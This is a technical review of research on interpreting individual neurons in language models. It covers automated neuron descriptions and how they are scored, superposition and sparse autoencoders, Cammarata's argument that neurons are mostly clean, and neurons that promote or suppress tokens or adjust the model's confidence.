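A good score doesn't show that the guesses are close enough for the model's purposes. Bills and colleagues therefore also devised an ablation score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the guesses and measures what happens to the output. Let $m(x)$ be the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $m_{\text{sim}}(x)$ the probabilities with guessed activations, and $m_{\text{mean}}(x)$ those with the neuron fixed at its average. With $D$ as a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the score is

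$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m_{\text{sim}}(x),\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m_{\text{mean}}(x),\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

If fixing the neuron at its average shifts the output by 0.010 and using the guesses shifts it by 0.004, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means the description was no more useful than the average. This test takes a lot of computation, so most published results use the correlation, which the researchers found a reasonable substitute.

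Most descriptions scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, reported that descriptions of over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Human-written descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's, so the low scores were partly due to using GPT-4 as the explainer. Scores were also lower in later layers and in larger models.

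Another experiment suggested that the neurons themselves contribute to the low scores. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in one layer and adjusted them step by step to raise the score. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The layer therefore has directions that are much easier to describe than its typical neuron, but they may not matter more to how the model works, because the search optimized only for how well a description fitted.

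The scoring also favours descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't". EleutherAI, a research group that develops similar tools, points out that a simulator that marks "stop" in every context can still achieve a high correlation, because the texts contain few other uses of the word.

### Testing the explanations on chosen sentences

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, looked for such errors in the highest-scoring explanations. About 1,700 neurons, roughly 0.6% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the researchers sampled 300 of them. They read each explanation as the claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation covers and nothing else.

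To test whether a neuron activated on all text that fit its explanation, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each in a sentence. To test whether it activated only on such text, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit. On average, neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fit their explanations, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit. The F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. A neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one described as responding to four-digit years activated on 1959 but not on 2003.

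Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, which makes the 50% a harsh figure and the 64% a generous one. If a neuron described as responding to colours had an activation of 5 on "violet" and 0.02 on "bakery", the activation on "bakery" would count against the explanation as much as a strong one would. For the 64%, even a trace of activation on "Thursday" would have counted as a success.

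How could explanations with such errors score at least 0.8? The original score used ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The mistake shows up only if a text containing "2001" is among the random ones. If a fraction $q$ of all texts contain it, the chance is

$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

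With one text in a thousand, that is about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation would nearly always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. They took prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is", and replaced a neuron's activation with the one it has when the year in the prompt is 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran these tests on groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, times or places. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital.

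Neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answers about as often as random neurons did, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had far more effect. In the first layer, the best 20% of these accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. The neurons therefore held the relevant information, but the explanations were a poor guide to it. Changing a single neuron did not have the predicted effect in any task.

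That last result is weaker evidence against the explanations than it seems. A neuron that detects years in general should be about equally active on 2000 and 2023, so swapping one activation for the other would change little even if the label "years" were exactly right.

The explanations fall short partly because natural language is vague. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contained the phrase "related to", and one read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better than English. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that requiring a single description leads to vague generalisations when a neuron responds to several things.

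### Descriptions for every neuron in Llama 3.1

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 per neuron. Neurons in this model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so each needed two descriptions, one for each sign. One neuron's largest positive activations were on phrases such as "east coast", and its largest negative activations were on places in the Pacific Northwest.

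Their main improvement was to write many descriptions and keep the best. In one example, a neuron's top texts included a legal notice in English, a chat reply in Russian and a sentence about black holes in Italian. Four of the five sampled descriptions, such as "technical information", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth was that the neuron responds to word fragments like "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ", and it scored 0.86. Someone who stopped after the first four might have concluded that the neuron responds to unrelated things.

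On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron, while the program had 25 attempts, so its higher score reflects easy repetition more than insight. Both averages also depend on the simulator, which Choi and colleagues had trained on descriptions similar to the ones it was scoring. With an untrained simulator, the program averaged 0.38 and the expert 0.34.

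The model, the texts, the explainer and the simulator all changed between GPT-2's score of 0.151 and Llama's 0.61, so the rise does not show that Llama's neurons are four times as interpretable. The scores also come mostly from top activations, with 20 top texts for every five random ones. Users of the descriptions found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Agents that describe neurons and test the descriptions

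Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later ones it affected, then clustered these small circuits into groups they call modes. Two passages on different subjects belong to the same mode if the network handles them the same way. Most of the neurons they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single mode, or one that accounted for most of the neuron's causal effect. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

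Counting modes partly changes the question, because Bolukbasi and colleagues counted subjects that a reader would recognise. A neuron could have several of their patterns but only one mode. The number of modes must also depend on how finely one divides the circuits.

AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description. Nick Cammarata, who had the original idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, is one of the authors, and his companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues more broadly that a network's own units are legible. The team report three tests of the descriptions:

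- A judge model with access to the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Replacing strong activations with simulated ones recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.
- From the descriptions, a model could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is the hardest to explain away, because someone who has misunderstood a neuron is unlikely to produce text that activates it more strongly than the strongest example in 10 billion tokens. The result shows that the description includes something that activates the neuron, but the description may not include everything that does.

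### Easy negatives, strong activations and the choice of corpus

The 95% figure depends on how easy it is to rule out random text. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado, but its description is too broad: "places in the western United States". A test has 100 passages about Colorado and 100 random ones, four of which mention the western United States. A judge who follows the description gets 196 of 200 right, or 98%. If passages about Utah and Nevada replace the random ones, the judge gets only 100 right, no better than guessing. High accuracy against random text therefore shows that a description is roughly about the right subject. Showing that it is precise requires near misses, like the sentences about Thursday in Huang and colleagues' study.

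The 73% is a share of the most damage the method could restore. If that maximum were 80% of all the damage, the simulation would have recovered 58% of the total. The figure is also specific to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues place most of a neuron's influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, which leaves out about 94% of tokens.

This choice is reasonable because removing the weakest activations barely raised the model's loss. A description of the strong activations may therefore cover most of what the neuron does for prediction on average. But Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand in Llama depended on neurons whose activations were below the range their descriptions covered.

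Looking only at the passages that activate a neuron most can also hide a second meaning. If a neuron's activation is around 10 on French text and around 8 on recipes, and the corpus has plenty of French, its top 20 passages will all be French. EleutherAI avoids this by drawing examples from every tenth of the activation range. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which studies sparse autoencoders rather than neurons, also offers guidelines for interpretations that hold over a broader set of contexts.

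*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), posted on LessWrong four days after the Goodfire study appeared, argues that success on familiar text is the wrong test because researchers want to interpret models largely to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet. It argues that a description should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. The post suggests trying gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

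The post reports no experiments, so it gives no reason to think that the Goodfire descriptions would fail on such text. The BERT study does, because changing the corpus was enough to make its neuron names wrong. A reversal as complete as neuron 221's is less likely with a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is far more varied than a collection of Quora questions. But the larger corpus doesn't make the descriptions more reliable on kinds of text it leaves out.

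Shone and Dunlap ran a more practical test, using neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, automatic descriptions and what the neurons add to the output. The chosen neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is evidence that neurons found this way work on a task they were not labelled for, although the test doesn't separate the contribution of the descriptions from that of the output information.

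## Superposition and rival explanations of neurons with several meanings

A neuron can have an accurate short description only if the things that activate it have something in common. In *Zoom In*, part of the Circuits project, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 and found many of them surprisingly easy to understand. They could see, for example, how the network builds a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But some neurons responded to things that seemed to have nothing in common, including one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, which is that cats and cars share no underlying feature, as far as anyone can tell, and the neuron just happened to acquire both.

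*Zoom In* also described a circuit that suggested how such neurons arise. One layer had a neuron that detected cars. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They thought it let the network use fewer neurons, because later layers could still distinguish cars from dogs using the combined activity of these neurons, provided the two rarely appeared together.

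### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* tests the idea in a network small enough to analyse completely. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes them into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, then tries to reconstruct the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

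Each column of $W$ is the direction that one feature gets in the smaller space. Training minimises the reconstruction error,

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature $i$. When features are usually present, the trained network gives the $m$ most important ones a dimension each and ignores the rest. When they are sparse, meaning rarely present, it stores more than $m$ features in overlapping directions.

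Take three equally important features, two dimensions and no bias. The best way to keep three directions apart in a plane is to place them 120 degrees from one another:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

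The second matrix gives the readings before the ReLU. An active feature contributes 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to each of the others.

| Features with value 1 | Readings before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative values and the reconstruction is exact. When two are active, the network outputs 0.5 for each, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Both coordinates of $h$ are polysemantic. The first coordinate is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two, and the second coordinate responds to the second and third features with opposite signs.

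A short calculation shows why sparsity matters. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two active features cost an error of 0.5 in total and three cost 3, so the triangle's expected loss is

$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12 + p^3\cdot 3 = \tfrac32\,p^2(1+p)$$

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess $p$ for the third, which gives a loss of $p(1-p)$. The triangle has a lower loss whenever $p$ is below 1/3. At $p = 0.05$ its loss is about 12 times lower, and at $p = 0.5$ it is more than twice as high.

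This toy model resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer, because its ReLU acts on the reconstructed features, not on the two coordinates of $h$. One could rotate the triangle by any angle without changing the reconstruction, so $h$ has no privileged basis. A second toy model in the same paper is closer to an MLP layer. Its hidden layer has its own ReLU and has to compute the absolute values of more inputs than it has neurons. Its neurons also took on several features when the inputs were sparse. Both models, however, start from a list of features that the researchers wrote, and nobody has such a list for language.

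### Training cleaner neurons

If superposition makes neurons polysemantic, a network that discourages superposition should have cleaner ones. Anthropic researchers tried this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) by changing the MLP's nonlinearity to

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers a disproportionate share. Four neurons with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) output about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The inputs (2, 2, 2, 2) form a vector of the same length, but the output is only (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A signal spread across many neurons therefore shrinks much more than one concentrated on a single neuron.

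Some of the researchers then judged 600 neurons from five sizes of model, without knowing which neurons came from the altered networks. They read passages that strongly activated each neuron and noted whether they could quickly find a clear hypothesis to explain the activations. They could do so for 35% of the neurons in the unaltered networks and 60% in the altered ones.

With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU restored the performance, but the researchers suspected that this step also allowed superposition to return. Normalisation rescales the layer's output, so when no neuron is strongly active, it amplifies the weak signals that SoLU has suppressed. Features could then remain in the small activations, where they would be missed by anyone reading only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly.

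The researchers considered these results moderate evidence for superposition. The hypothesis predicts the drop in performance, but a new nonlinearity could also hurt a model for other reasons. The experiment is stronger evidence that a modest change of architecture can make many more neurons look interpretable.

### Dictionaries in place of neurons

The next attempt left the network alone and tried to separate the features after training. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to rewrite the layer's activation vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

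$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. Training penalises the squared reconstruction error and, through an L1 term, the sum of the feature activations, so only a few features are active on any token. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096. Bricken and colleagues chose this fairly weak method partly because a stronger one might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

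One feature responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. That share was 98% for strong activations and 25% for the weakest. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The team searched the 20 passages that most activated each neuron and found only one passage with Arabic text across all the neurons. The feature's direction had sizeable components on at least 27 neurons. A second transformer, trained from a different random seed, had a feature that correlated with this one at 0.91.

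To compare typical features with typical neurons, one member of the team scored both on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The scale covered how confident and specific the explanation was and how well it fitted the activations and the effect on the output. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could form no hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Claude's explanations also predicted with 74% accuracy which tokens a feature promotes, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

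The gap is large, but it comes from one annotator and 162 features and neurons. The analysis also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active. The network is an extreme case too, since its 512 neurons have to handle every kind of text in a large corpus, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. Neurons in such a small layer are more likely to have several meanings, whatever the mechanism. The result shows that dictionary features can be far clearer than neurons, but not how unclear neurons are in a large model.

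Even so, the field had good reasons to move to dictionaries. If superposition is common, a researcher who examines a layer neuron by neuron will never find the Arabic feature. An SAE finds it without labels and can be applied to any layer. Turning a feature off also made the matching tokens less likely, as expected. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as removing the layer did. However, researchers who use an SAE are studying an approximation of the network, and what it leaves out may matter.

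Bricken and colleagues also admitted a gap in the theory, because the toy models had largely left out features that occur together and have similar effects on the output. Their dictionaries contained clusters of similar features, such as several for base64-encoded text, which split further as the dictionary grew.

### Several meanings without superposition

Bricken's team first tried to train networks without superposition, going as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This ruled out overlapping combinations of active neurons, yet the neurons were still polysemantic.

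Suppose four situations, A to D, are equally common, and each calls for a different next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two. The average losses are

$$\tfrac14\cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

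so training favours the neuron with two meanings. In superposition, other neurons would reveal whether A or B was present. Here the network has discarded that information, and no dictionary could recover it.

Features may also lie along directions that don't match the neuron axes even when there are enough neurons for all of them, as in the rotated example of the plural noun and the past-tense verb. A rotation would then be enough to separate them. A third possibility is that the neuron has one meaning that nobody has recognised. Superposition is therefore only one explanation of observed polysemanticity, and the only one for which a larger dictionary is the right tool.

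The hypothesis also assumes that features are directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should produce more of that concept. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. He searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiments show that a network can process directions in this way, but not that it often does so on ordinary text.

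### Cammarata's re-reading of the vision evidence

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and, by his own account, believed its conclusion for years. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, he argues that he and his colleagues misread both famous examples. He describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new account of the cat-and-car neuron, in which it responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars. This account is easier to test than the old one, because other V-shaped things should also activate the neuron. For the circuit with the dog neurons, Cammarata points out that no later neuron reads the combination that was supposed to store the car. That is a serious problem for the original account, since storing a feature this way has no benefit if the network never retrieves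 it. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that the original account requires.

He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that have since become standard. In the retrained model, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He attributes the original result to a design that made the late layers overflow, and to weak tools.

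The last layer of InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons and the classifier has 1,000 classes, so superposition may have been of little use there. Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should use the same neurons to represent unrelated things. He reports that smaller networks instead had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, where larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had proposed the same kind of splitting for words in capitals.

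The SoLU study suggests some caution. It also made neurons look cleaner by changing the architecture, but its researchers suspected that other features had moved into the weak activations. The same could have happened in the retrained image networks, and ruling it out requires examining their weak activations as closely as their strong ones.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first detects one thing and during training comes to detect related things, then things related to those. One language neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary pair. The idea first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper he co-wrote on image-and-text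 models, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

Recursive generalisation and superposition give different reasons why two meanings share a neuron. Under recursive generalisation, each new meaning grows out of an existing one, and a researcher with checkpoints from training can follow the steps. If superposition is the cause, many other pairings would have worked about equally well, so a pairing reveals almost nothing.

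People may find links between a neuron's roles only after the fact. Cats and cars both have V shapes, but a determined person could probably connect many pairs of things. To guard against this, the BERT study of top-activating sentences gave its judges random directions as well as neurons. A similar control here would pair the main role of one neuron with the side role of another and measure how often judges find a plausible link. In a stricter test, judges would predict a neuron's later side roles from an early checkpoint.

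### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each sign a pole. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. By contrast, he says that about 1.7% of neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 study were interpretable by its most generous measure.

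Counting poles instead of neurons raises the share that count as clean. The Llama neuron that responds to the east coast with one sign and the Pacific Northwest with the other counts as two clean poles rather than one neuron with two meanings. This is defensible because later layers receive the sign and can distinguish the two. But if 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons are clean on both sides, and most of those could still have a different meaning on each side.

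Cammarata himself raises the larger difficulty of deciding what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who looks only at strong activations finds one job, but including the weak ones might give three, or one job with a broader name. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related things. In the sets he examined more closely, judging by strong activations, around 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small.

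His tools could also make the count too high. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Bricken and colleagues had used nearly the opposite standard. Their annotator saw passages from the whole range of activations, because many neurons that look monosemantic at their highest activations are polysemantic at lower ones. The median score of 0 and the figure of 90% therefore come from different standards as well as different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much clearer neurons have become. That would require scoring both models on the same scale.

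Cammarata replies that a single score matters far less than the reason things share a neuron. Tigges and colleagues avoid the question in the companion paper by counting modes instead of meanings. But a neuron with a single mode may still respond to texts that a reader would call unrelated, which matters to someone who wants to use it to detect one topic.

### Objections from outside Goodfire

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings. His point is compatible with Cammarata's, because Hilton was describing how much researchers have understood so far and Cammarata how much they could understand. Hilton's estimate is still a useful corrective, because naming every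 neuron would not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

The compound-word neurons in Pythia are harder for Cammarata to explain. Reinterpreting two examples from an image classifier does not explain these neurons, and "prime factors" has no obvious connection with "International Coven". However, the neurons came from the early layers of small models, so they are consistent with his claim that most neurons in large models are clean.

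Some independent work supports him. Arora and colleagues had found that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those from SAEs, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neither study tested the 90% figure. inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test that figure on 28 November 2026 and asked Goodfire to criticise its first results.

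### Superposition in the residual stream

Neurons could be mostly free of superposition even if it occurs elsewhere in a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. She also notes that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

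Her remaining reason is that the stream needs much more compression. In GPT2-medium, for example, 98,304 MLP neurons write into a stream of 1,024 numbers, or 96 neurons per coordinate.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard neurons as polysemantic, with each contributing to different features in different contexts. But they describe a problem that would remain even if each unit had only one meaning. To calculate how strongly an early unit drives a later one, one multiplies the vector that the early unit writes to the stream by the weights with which the later unit reads from it. Unrelated vectors overlap in a crowded stream, so this calculation can show a connection between unrelated units. In the triangle, the first feature changes the reading for the second by −0.5 although the two are unrelated. They call such connections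 interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Connections between MLP neurons in different layers pass through the same stream, so they should have the same interference. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A large weight between two well-understood neurons may likewise have no effect on what the model does, so a researcher has to check on real text whether both are ever active at once.

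## Describing a neuron by what it adds to the output

Passages that activate a neuron show when it is active, but not how it affects the prediction. An MLP neuron's weights partly show this effect. Neuron $j$ can only add one fixed vector, column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap therefore treat each neuron as a ready-made steering vector, one that pushes the model's output in some direction and that the context turns on or off.

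To see which direction that is, one can use the matrix that turns the final stream vector into scores for the next token. This unembedding matrix, $W_U$, has one row per token in the vocabulary, and a token's score, or logit, is the product of its row and the stream vector. Because the stream is a sum, so are the logits, and the share that comes directly from a neuron with activation $a$ and output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ is

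$$\Delta\,\text{logits} = a\, W_U w_{\text{out}}$$

In a made-up example, the stream has three numbers and the vocabulary has four tokens. The neuron's output weights are (0.4, 0, 0.2) and its activation is 2. Without the neuron, all four tokens would be equally likely.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score, $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ | Probability without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
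| tea | (2, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 25% | 53% |
| coffee | (2, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 25% | 35% |
| run | (−1, 0, 2) | 0 | 25% | 7% |
| red | (0, 2, −1) | −0.2 | 25% | 5% |

The neuron makes words for hot drinks more likely. "Run" becomes less likely even though its score is 0, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A neuron that added 5 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged.

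The order of the scores is the same for every positive activation, so this reading can be done without any text. However, it leaves out the normalisation step just before the unembedding and whatever later layers do with the vector.

### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each neuron as a memory cell. Its input weights are a key, which the layer compares with the stream vector, and its output weights are the value that a good match retrieves. Others had already noticed that feed-forward layers resemble neural memory, an earlier design that differs mainly in passing the matches through a softmax. Geva and colleagues went on to study what the memories contain.

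"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer language model with 65,536 neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, it compared the token most promoted by the vector the neuron adds to the output with the token that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the match rate then rose to 3.5%. A random guess from the model's vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens would be right 0.0004% of the time.

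That baseline is too easy to beat, because some next words are much more common than others. "The" alone makes up about one English word in twenty, so always guessing "the" might do better than 3.5%. Shuffling the values among the keys would have been a fairer test. Some individual cases are more convincing. One neuron's value favoured "part", and 46 of the 50 passages that activated it most continued with that word, as in "owing in large part".

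In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) examined whether a value's top tokens have something in common. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of 280 values and noted any pattern that covered at least four of them. The top tokens for one GPT-2 value included "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein", and those for another included "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

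| Source of the top tokens | Tokens that fit a pattern, Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors with the same mean and spread | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole layer outputs, ignoring stopwords and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Single neurons did clearly better than random vectors here, whereas BERT's hidden-state dimensions had done no better than random directions when people read their top sentences. The patterns also appeared in every layer, including the early ones where values had not matched the next word. Neurons in those early layers may therefore add something readable that isn't a prediction of the next word.

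Even a complete list of the tokens each neuron promotes is not enough to determine which token the whole layer promotes. In the 2020 study, a typical passage activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of their combined output was not the top token of any single neuron in the layer.

### Neurons that promote or suppress tokens

Gurnee and colleagues automated the search in GPT2-medium using the distribution of each neuron's scores over the vocabulary. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are near zero. Skew shows whether those extreme scores are mostly positive or negative.

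| Role | Shape of the scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skew | Promotes numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years |
| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skew | Suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | High variance | Promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses the others |

Almost all the universal neurons in later layers, the ones with close matches in other training runs, had one of these roles. In all five GPT2-medium models, prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the network, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them in the last few layers. This pattern might have been an artifact of GPT-2 using the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, but five Pythia models gave largely the same result.

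Suppression neurons also matter in the last layers. This corrects the 2022 conclusion by Geva and colleagues that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens.

Suppression neurons are easy to mislabel from text alone. Neurons that suppress years are active far more often when the next token is a year, so someone reading the passages that activate one most strongly would conclude that it predicts years, when it actually makes them less likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many promoting and suppressing neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could.

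### Neurons that change confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium seemed to do nothing, because it added almost the same amount to every logit. Its scores varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron in the model. Yet its weights were the 15th largest, even though training penalises large weights and a last-layer neuron can affect only the next-token prediction.

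The explanation lies in the final normalisation, which divides the stream vector by a measure of its own size, $s$. Let $x$ be the stream vector without the neuron. If the unembedding ignores the neuron's vector, so that $W_U w_{\text{out}} \approx 0$, then

$$\text{logits} = \frac{W_U\,(x + a\,w_{\text{out}})}{s(x + a\,w_{\text{out}})} \approx \frac{W_U\,x}{s(x + a\,w_{\text{out}})}$$

(This leaves out a step that subtracts the mean.) The neuron affects the denominator but not the numerator. It makes the stream vector longer, which shrinks all the logits together.

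Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and so probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the neuron doubles $s$, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 51%, 31% and 19%. The tokens stay in the same order, but the model is less confident, so its prediction has higher entropy. To double $s$, a neuron writing at right angles to the rest of the stream has to add a vector about 1.7 times as long as the rest, which would explain the large weights.

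When Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron's activation at higher values, entropy rose and the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron one layer earlier writes in almost the opposite direction and lowers entropy. But they chose the activation values, so the experiment shows what these neurons can do rather than what they normally do. They also saw cases where a higher activation lowered entropy.

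Stolfo and colleagues filled part of this gap. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the loss changed, first normally and then with $s$ held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained with $s$ fixed. This test starts from the neurons' actual activations on ordinary text, so it is better evidence that the model uses them this way.

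They also found how such a long vector can have so little direct effect on the logits. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. This is surprising because the unembedding maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits, so there is no obvious reason for any direction to go nearly unused. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

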